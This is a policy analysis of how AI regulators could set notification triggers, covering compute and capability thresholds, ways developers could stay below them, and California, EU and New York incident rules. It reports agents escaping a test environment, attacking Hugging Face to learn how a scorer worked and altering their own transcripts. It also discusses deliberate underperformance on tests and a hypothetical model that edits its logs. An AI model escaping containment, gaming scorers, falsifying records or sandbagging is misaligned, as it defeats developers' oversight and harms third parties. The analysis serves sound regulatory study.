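Their reasoning shows why a capability threshold could be useful to a regulator. The chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe is the product of three probabilities: that it is able to, that it would try if it could, and that the safeguards would fail if it tried. Suppose that for Osier these are 2%, 10% and 50%. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If later training makes Osier certainly able, the risk rises fiftyfold to 5%, although Osier is no more inclined to misbehave and its safeguards are no worse.

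At that point, the developer can no longer rely on the model's limited ability to cause harm. It has to show that the model would not try, or that the safeguards would hold, and METR found Anthropic's evidence weakest on those two questions. The regulator could use a notice to decide when to start demanding better evidence on both, but not as evidence that the model was misaligned.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already drawn this kind of reassurance from the limited capabilities of much weaker models. There is no settled replacement for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or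 only better at those tests.

A regulator would also want notice before a model's limited ability stopped being a good reason for confidence. Anthropic's report acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that these could change suddenly as models grow. A threshold set at the point of danger would leave no time to improve the safeguards.

### How quickly a threshold can pass

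Cybersecurity shows how little time there may be. A model that can break into a well-defended network may also be better able to break out of its developer's test environment. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network in a simulation run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

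On 1 December, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

The test differed from a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's framework. If Osier's developer had set its threshold at breaking into a hardened network, models would have passed it less than eight months after beating a much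 easier network.

Tests by an outside company, Irregular, show a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on challenges involving real software rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level. Osier's developer had allowed for a 2.5-fold rise in its success rate, mostly from better prompts and tools. The 4.5-fold gain on easy challenges would have exceeded that margin, and the gains on medium and hard challenges would have used up most of it.

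Models can also improve without getting a new name. In the institute's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the previous version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A requirement to test each new model only once would have missed that change. Anthropic's regular risk reports can be six months apart, so its rule for extra reports between them may matter more than the schedule.

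Crossing a capability threshold does not mean that a model has become riskier in every way. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized tasks, which is evidence about the model's own propensities. On misuse by people, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator that received only a capability notice would learn that Astra could do more damage, but would not see the company's evidence that it was better behaved or have a chance to question that evidence.

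Cybersecurity is also unusually easy to test, because a model either gets into the network or does not. In tests of covert sabotage, the testers must decide what counts as success and whether a real reviewer would have noticed. A model could cross a sabotage threshold just as quickly without producing such a clear result.

### How capability could enter the law

The EU has come closest to basing notification on measured capability, through its voluntary Code of Practice. For each of the main systemic risks, including loss of control, providers that sign the Code must define *risk tiers* based on capabilities, and may also include propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any their models have reached, and providers must leave a safety margin for weak testing and later improvements.

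Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions. Osier's developer might forecast a 20% chance that a model will reach the next tier by June and a 60% chance by December. The company includes these estimates in its safety framework, which it must give to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the framework.

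A forecast could give the Commission more warning than a notice that a model has crossed a threshold, because the forecast may arrive before the model exists. If several companies expected to reach the same tier in the autumn, the AI Office could prepare its own tests over the summer. But companies that have not signed the Code do not have to make forecasts, and a forecast based on steady progress would have been little use for a jump like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The Commission should assume that a model may reach a tier well before the forecast date.

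Regulators could also classify models by their benchmark scores. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies on the regulation of general-purpose models in October 2025. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), they covered compute thresholds, how to identify high-impact capabilities, the role of safety benchmarks, and how to account for changes in a model's behavior. Identifying high-impact capabilities matters most here because the AI Act already defines them by comparison with the most advanced models.

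A benchmark rule could follow that definition directly. For example, providers could have to notify the Commission of any model that scores within 14 points of the leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a gap of about a year's progress. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 174, so the threshold would now be 160. It would rise automatically as the best models improved, and it would apply equally to efficient models and those that had used much more compute.

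A notification rule based on a general capability score would be better at finding advanced models than models that might escape control. A general score combines many abilities, such as mathematics and coding, and may barely reflect how well a model can hide what it is doing. A model could also be dangerous in one area while its general score was 30 points behind the leader's. The rule would need separate thresholds for particular abilities, and a good test for each.

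O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed that developers and outside researchers report evidence of dangerous capabilities to a central coordinator. The system would not rely on a single score. Some reports could be mandatory and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass important reports to the government agencies and companies best placed to respond. Security researchers already use a similar process to warn software makers about flaws before criminals can exploit them.

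Because outsiders could report too, the system would depend less on the developer's own tests. It would also work well for cybersecurity, where early warning gives software makers time to fix weaknesses. It is less obvious what other organizations could do about a model's ability to sabotage its developer, since the developer controls the code, the logs and the model. A report of that ability would be useful only if the recipient had the power to inspect the developer's safeguards or require better ones.

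A law could also require companies to follow their own frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But a company can keep its stricter promises separate from the ones the law covers. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally (summarized in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Regulators can't rely on a threshold that a company is free to change, but that freedom makes companies more willing to write down strict ones.

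### Who chooses the test and judges the result

The main objection to capability triggers is that the developer often chooses the scenario, the test and the passing level, runs the test, and decides whether the model has passed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic in effect promises to have a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to find it just below the threshold.

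Even an honest company can underestimate a model's capability, because testers might use weak prompts or stop too soon, or the model might deliberately underperform. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but they concede that it also strengthens the incentive to produce a low estimate. Compute estimates have a similar problem near the threshold, but an outsider can compare them with records of chips and electricity. There are no such records for a judgment that a model could not replace a team of researchers.

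Outside testing helps. The UK institute ran its own tests on OpenAI's models, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how well Anthropic had supported its conclusions. Anthropic's policy requires at least one external reviewer to examine a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. But this requirement applies only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and whether it has crossed is most disputed just before then. Redactions can also keep readers from checking a reviewer's conclusions, as they did with METR's assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic.

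The EU is in a better position than a private evaluator, because the Commission can demand access to a model and run its own tests. It could choose the scenarios and passing levels, keep some test questions secret, and require developers to report the prompts and tools they used. It would need enough skilled staff to keep the tests ahead of the models, which Anthropic did not manage to do with its own tests for automated research.

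A law could also require notice when a developer can no longer confidently rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, rather than only when the model has crossed it. Anthropic used roughly this rule when it began writing misalignment reports for models that it believed were still below its threshold. Under such a law, the company would have had to send notice when its estimate was 1.97 against a threshold of two. The regulator would receive more false alarms, and developers might still overstate their confidence, but they would need positive evidence that a model was below the threshold to justify not sending notice.

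## How can each kind of trigger be avoided?

Developers can avoid every kind of trigger, often without breaking the law. They can reach a given capability with less training compute, test a model too lightly to find a dangerous ability, avoid looking for misconduct, or deny that their model caused an accident. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has deliberately kept a model below a compute threshold, but US companies changed their behavior when Congress raised a similar threshold for reporting mergers.

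### Four ways to stay below a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques a developer could use to stay below a compute threshold. All four are also ordinary ways to build better or cheaper models, so using one is not evidence that a developer is trying to avoid the threshold. The paper dates from the end of 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force. Its estimates of compute savings come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes.

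*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialized dataset. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then fine-tune it so heavily that it is effectively continuing the general training. This costs about as much as one long training run, so the developer benefits only if the law counts the two rounds separately. The American order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted.

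Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute^−0.15, and looked for the smallest improvement that would be statistically reliable, which they put at a 2% fall in loss. The compute needed is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

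That is 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%. For a model at the American threshold, they estimated that this much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, so the rule would affect only large organizations. Most fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original compute. But they cite a method that greatly improved a model's results on practical tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of that compute. A 15% rule would miss it.

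A developer can also use an existing model to train a new one. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Kickstarting* and *reincarnation* are similar techniques in which trained agents speed up the training of new ones. The amount of compute saved varies widely. In one experiment the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, and in another case distillation took a fiftieth of the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos use a tenfold saving as a rough upper figure. Training a student takes little compute if the developer already has a suitable teacher, but a developer that has to train the teacher first will use more compute in total.

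This kind of avoidance is hardest to detect when the developer never releases the teacher model. Suppose a company uses a private model with 400 billion active parameters to write 1 trillion tokens, then trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include them. Writing the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes 3 × 10^24. The total that counts is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, because the Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission could argue that the teacher is itself on the market because the company needs it to make a product it sells, but the guidelines do not settle this question.

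Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. The law could cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, but this works only if the regulator knows about the teacher. Or the law could lower the threshold tenfold for student models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. This lower threshold would have been manageable at the end of 2024, when fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10^24.

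*Model expansion* means adding new parameters to a trained model and then training the larger result. The larger model learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. Studies found that this saved 20% to 76% of training compute. The highest figure was for an image model, while two language models in the same study saved 39% and 60%. Expansion requires little extra compute, since training the small starting model took only 1% of the total in one experiment. But the experiments used small models, and the savings may differ for models near the threshold.

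Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. The Commission's guidelines already require developers to add the compute used to train the starting model. This rule prevents a developer from splitting one large total into two small ones, but it doesn't account for the compute that expansion saves.

The remaining technique shifts compute from training to *inference*, which means running the finished model. The model might write many answers and select the best, or reason at greater length. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for each answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less. They propose converting the extra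 inference compute into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer would then count as a model trained with about 10^26 FLOP.

How much compute this technique saves the developer depends on how much people use the model. By the paper's figures, a model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, and one trained with 10^26 uses about 10^12. For a 1,000-token answer, the smaller model would use 10^17 FLOP at 1,000 times its normal compute, while the larger would use 10^15. Training the smaller model takes about 10^26 FLOP less, but the extra compute per answer would cancel that saving after about a billion answers. A popular chatbot could soon give that many, but a company that used the model only for its own research might never do so. The technique is therefore most attractive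 for the kind of internal use in which a misaligned model could most easily interfere with its developer's work.

If the savings held for models as large as Osier and the smaller invented model used earlier to explain counting, a developer could match each of them with this much training compute, in FLOP:

| Technique | Smaller model | Osier |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
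| Reusing a model, with a tenfold saving | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Expanding a model, with a 76% saving | 8.6 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Using more compute per answer, with a hundredfold saving | 3.6 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |

Each technique could bring the smaller model below the EU threshold. For Osier, only extra inference would be enough by itself.

### Compute used after training

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code all leave out inference. California's threshold also depends on training. The EU does count some inference before release, such as the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, but Recital 111 of the AI Act limits the count to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment".

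Lawmakers had practical reasons to focus on training. When they chose the thresholds, what the best models could do depended largely on a few very long training runs at a few companies. Unlike training compute, the compute that customers will later use for each task is hard to estimate in advance, and customers can combine many answers without telling the developer. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run.

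Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already sell. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count the tokens in each request, including those a model uses for reasoning, and limit how many requests a customer can make. A law could require notice when a provider lets a model use more than a set amount of compute per answer, as measured by these token counts. Two other methods need a few years of engineering, two need more basic research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is still speculative.

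Ansari's readiness ratings cover only whether the technology exists, and a provider that wants to avoid a threshold controls its own meters. Those meters also don't cover models that people download and run on their own machines. Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty methods inadequate against an operator with a state's resources, and none fully adequate. The ratings are partly a matter of judgment. A second person independently rated seven of the methods and agreed with Ansari on five.

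### When another company modifies the model

In the EU, a provider can't avoid the threshold by fine-tuning its own model, because the European Commission counts later training toward the same total. But if another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. As a guide, it looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

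If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Original model | Modification that makes the modifier a provider |
|---|---|
| Osier, with its compute known | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| A systemic-risk model of unknown compute | More than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| A model known to have used 8 × 10^24 FLOP | More than 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
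| An ordinary general-purpose model of unknown compute | More than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for the modified model. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission expects few companies to exceed the limit for now.

This rule exempts a great deal of further training. If Osier's compute were public, another company could train it further with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the amount that makes a new model subject to notice, and still not count as a provider. If the developer had kept the figure secret and nobody could estimate it, the limit would be about thirty times lower. The rule therefore lets modifiers use more compute when the original developer discloses its own.

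A model can also cross the threshold without anyone having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.6 × 10^24. The total of 1.06 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the first company's model is below it and the second company's modification used less than a third of the original compute. If the first company had done the extra training itself, or hired the second to do it, it would have had to notify the Commission. The guidelines do not explain how to treat a series of companies that each add slightly less than a third.

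Changes in a model's conduct are the easiest to miss because they need little compute. Ansari cites research showing that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training. If doing this to Osier took 1% of its training compute, it would use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% of the limit. The European Commission could still find that such a change significantly affected systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only a guide. But its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider, so few companies would expect to have to report it.

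### Weak tests and capability triggers

A developer can avoid a capability trigger through its choice of test. The law might name an ability, such as hiding a harmful change in software, but someone must still design the tasks that test for it. Osier's developer could use a programming language that Osier handles badly, or warn the human reviewers to expect a hidden change in every job. Either choice would lower Osier's score without making Osier less dangerous in ordinary work.

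The timing of tests can matter just as much. The developer could test Osier in March, then give it better tools and more training in April. It could also postpone testing. Under some rules, such as Anthropic's policy for extra risk reports, the deadline starts only when the company determines that a model has crossed a threshold, so delaying that determination also delays the deadline. A law could prevent this by requiring tests at fixed points, such as before the first internal use and after any major round of training.

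The effort that testers make can also decide the result. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a test with a single attempt would badly understate the danger. Spending limits have a similar effect. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra against its hardest network, the median cost was $168. A limit of $100 per attempt would have stopped at least half of those runs before they finished.

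Test results also depend on inference compute. On one mathematics benchmark that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, generating ten times as many answers improved results as much as using five times the training compute. A developer that tests a model with ten attempts per problem and then sells a service that makes a hundred would, in effect, be testing a much weaker model than the one it sells. Regulators could require developers to test with at least as much compute, and tools at least as good, as customers will have.

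Models can also underperform on tests deliberately, so a low score is not proof that a model lacks an ability.

Finally, the developer controls what it reports. It could test a different model from the one it releases, or disclose only the favorable results. Ansari found that major providers publish test results, but none in a form that an outsider can verify cryptographically. A regulator with access to the model could detect many of these tricks by repeating the tests.

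### Behavior and harm triggers

The simplest way to avoid a behavior trigger is not to look for misconduct. An engineer found Osier's edited logs after three weeks. If the developer had deleted all its logs after two weeks, the engineer would have found nothing to report. A developer that does find misconduct can call it an artifact of a test. This is sometimes true, because tests can contain strange instructions or temptations that would never occur in ordinary use. But California's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception gives a developer a reason to describe a doubtful case as a test. A law could reduce both problems by requiring developers to keep and search their logs, and to report serious misconduct in tests as well.

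A developer can rarely hide the events that meet a harm trigger, so it is more likely to dispute their cause or severity. When Osier cuts off power and two people die, the developer can blame the electricity company's map. The EU definition of a serious incident covers indirect harm, which weakens this defense but does not rule it out. Severity is easier to dispute when nobody dies. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible to count, and a developer could argue that a blackout is reversible because the power came back on. It could also report many small harms separately, so that none looks serious.

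Behavior triggers are the easiest to avoid, and their avoidance is the hardest to prove. Training with less compute takes skill and may produce a weaker model, and the results of weak capability tests may not hold up when someone else repeats them. An accident usually leaves victims and witnesses who can challenge the developer's account. But a developer can avoid a behavior trigger by never recording what its model does inside the company, which leaves outsiders almost nothing to examine later. The developer also loses the chance to find out whether its model is working against it.

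### Have AI developers stayed below a threshold on purpose?

No public evidence shows that developers have deliberately avoided a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways they could do so but don't name any developer that has. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but this is not evidence of avoidance either, since the company has other reasons to save compute and supports a lower threshold.

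The lack of evidence of avoidance is only weak reassurance. Many developers keep their compute secret, and the Commission does not publish the notices it receives. Avoidance might show up as an unusual number of models just below 10^25 FLOP, but such a cluster would be hard to see because only a few dozen models are near the threshold and outside estimates of their compute can be wrong by a factor of two.

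The largest companies probably have little to gain from keeping a single model below the threshold, because they already have other models above it and the Commission can designate a sufficiently capable model regardless of its compute. A smaller company whose only large model would be slightly above the threshold is likely to be more tempted, because staying below it could spare the company the extra duties altogether.

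### How companies responded to a threshold for mergers

US merger law provides quantitative evidence of how companies respond to a notification threshold. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait, typically 10 to 30 days, before completing it. In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). The change did not affect which mergers were legal.

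In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment, with data on more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. He compared mergers that no longer had to be reported with larger ones that companies had to report throughout. In each group, he also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. Competitors had the most to gain from the exemption because the agencies are most likely to object to their mergers. These comparisons help separate the effect of the new threshold from economic changes that affected all mergers.

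Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the exempt deals but not among the larger ones. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year. Over ten years, the companies bought in those extra mergers had about $50 billion of revenue. The result barely changed when he left out the largest mergers or the software industry.

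The study does not show that the additional mergers did harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold increased merger activity but points out that the study's industry categories are often far broader than the markets companies compete in. Some of the additional mergers may have been harmless deals that companies had avoided because of the cost and uncertainty of a review. About 13 mergers a year were blocked before the change and 9 a year after it, which is too few to show a clear effect.

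The study also does not show that companies adjusted their prices to fall just below $50 million. The law forbids such adjustments. Wollmann could not reliably measure them because companies favor round numbers, and the cluster of deals at exactly $50 million hides any cluster just below it. In his data, 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million, while only seven were worth between $49.85 million and $49.95 million and nine between $50.05 million and $50.15 million.

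The ban on such adjustments is part of a broader rule against arranging a deal to avoid notification. In March 2026, two US senators suggested that the chipmaker Nvidia might have broken this rule, according to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026). Nvidia had licensed technology from another chipmaker, Groq, and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company, apparently without notifying the agencies. The Commission's rules for counting training compute contain no similar test of purpose, so they treat a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP the same way whether the developer chose that size to avoid notice or to save money.

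Companies also responded to the merger threshold by disclosing less. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that after 2001 the number of mergers with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Publishing the terms of an exempt merger could draw the agencies' attention to it. An AI developer below a compute threshold might likewise publish less about its model's training and abilities, which would make it harder for the Commission to decide whether to designate the model.

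The antitrust agencies kept their power to challenge exempt mergers, but they investigated almost none of them once the notices stopped. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold could also go unused, because developers do not have to notify it of those models. AI developers have less reason than merging companies to avoid giving notice, because notifying the Commission does not delay training, while merging companies must wait and may face a legal challenge. The testing, security and risk-assessment duties that come with the EU classification give developers a stronger reason to stay below the threshold than notification does.

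## What happens when a compute threshold decides who must report incidents?

California uses a compute threshold to decide which developers must report incidents, so a badly placed threshold can deprive the state of incident reports, a much greater loss than one missed notice. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A state official said that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The compute threshold may have been one reason, but the law's narrow definition of an incident was probably enough by itself to exempt OpenAI. The EU's definition is wider, and two legal commentators argue that OpenAI had to report the incident there.

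### Which developers and models California covers

AGORA's archived text of California's SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Integer and floating-point operations both count, so a developer can't get below the threshold by changing the number format. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

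A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model or started to. The company must itself have used that much compute, or intend to. So a startup that fine-tuned Osier would not become a frontier developer, even though its version would be well above the threshold.

The threshold also limits which incidents a frontier developer has to report, because the duty covers only its frontier models. If Osier's developer also trained a smaller model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and that model deceived the company's engineers, the law would encourage a report but not require one. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, the same would be true of incidents involving those models.

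The law is less clear about models still in training. Osier's developer becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, because it has started a run it expects to pass 10^26 operations. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that amount, and Osier doesn't reach it until the sixth week. If Osier misbehaved in the third week, its developer could argue that the incident did not yet involve a frontier model.

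SB 53 also has a revenue test. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The framework must explain how the company manages the risk that a model will get around its oversight.

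The bill's author narrowed it to answer opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The changes excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Brookings, a research institute, expects the final law to apply to only a handful of developers, which face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

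The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of the following:

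- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

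The first three are harm triggers and the last is a behavior trigger. The second and the last depend on what counts as a *catastrophic risk*. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several listed things, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

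The harm triggers are set so high that a model could escape, break into a dozen companies and do $900 million of damage without meeting any of them, as long as it injured nobody.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

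Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. So outsiders may never learn that a particular incident happened unless the company or a victim discloses it.

### How California can change the definitions

The state's Department of Technology has to review the compute threshold and the revenue test every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass an amendment to make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general make adjustments by regulation.

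According to the California Department of Technology, the review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so the department could recommend an ideal compute threshold without changing the list of events that companies have to report. The department stopped accepting public comments at the end of May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

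### The New York and Illinois laws

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits it with inspiring both. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the Act's deadline as 72 hours, while California and the EU's Code of Practice set deadlines according to severity. The Act also lacks California's whistleblower protections. Those protections matter if a company decides that an incident doesn't qualify, because an employee who disagrees may be the only other person who knows about it.

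The two think tanks differ mainly in emphasis. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The Carnegie report also supports disclosure to gather evidence, but it recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The events of July are the best evidence so far on that point.

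### How OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began while the company was training several research models in May and June that it did not plan to release. The company ran many copies of these models as agents, which it had meant to keep separate from one another and, in many cases, off the internet. On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a shared software service, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled the company's later security response did not know how significant it was.

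On 4 July, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. OpenAI's security team repaired it, deleting the agents' messages in the process, and the company resumed testing its models' hacking skills. By 8 July, the agents had found a new way to communicate.

OpenAI later invited outside researchers to study what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

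The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. OpenAI says one unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, also took part and copied some private test data to a public page.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many of them had impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. In its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), the company reported that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had earned their answers honestly.

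That belief also led agents to tamper with the records of their own actions. METR found small, successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, but joined the attack anyway. OpenAI describes the behavior as misaligned with the models' tasks and calls the incident a "warning shot".

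Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, the day the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

METR's findings are much stronger on what the agents did than on how OpenAI handled the incident, which was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on AI tools to read much of the material, and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin as saying that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question. Most of what the public knows about the warning signs in May comes from OpenAI.

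### Why California's law did not cover the attack

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He could have meant the compute threshold or the definition of an incident. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This suggests he meant the definition, because the explanation concerns the kind of event rather than the size of the model.

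The statute supports him on the harm triggers. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured as a result, and no public account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. The models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed. Both kinds of conduct appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the attack did too little damage to meet that definition.

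Whether the deception clause requires a report is harder to decide. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and falsified some of their own records, which favors a report. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit *this behavior*, meaning deception of the developer, although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. The case for excluding the events of May and June is weaker still, because many of them happened in ordinary training.

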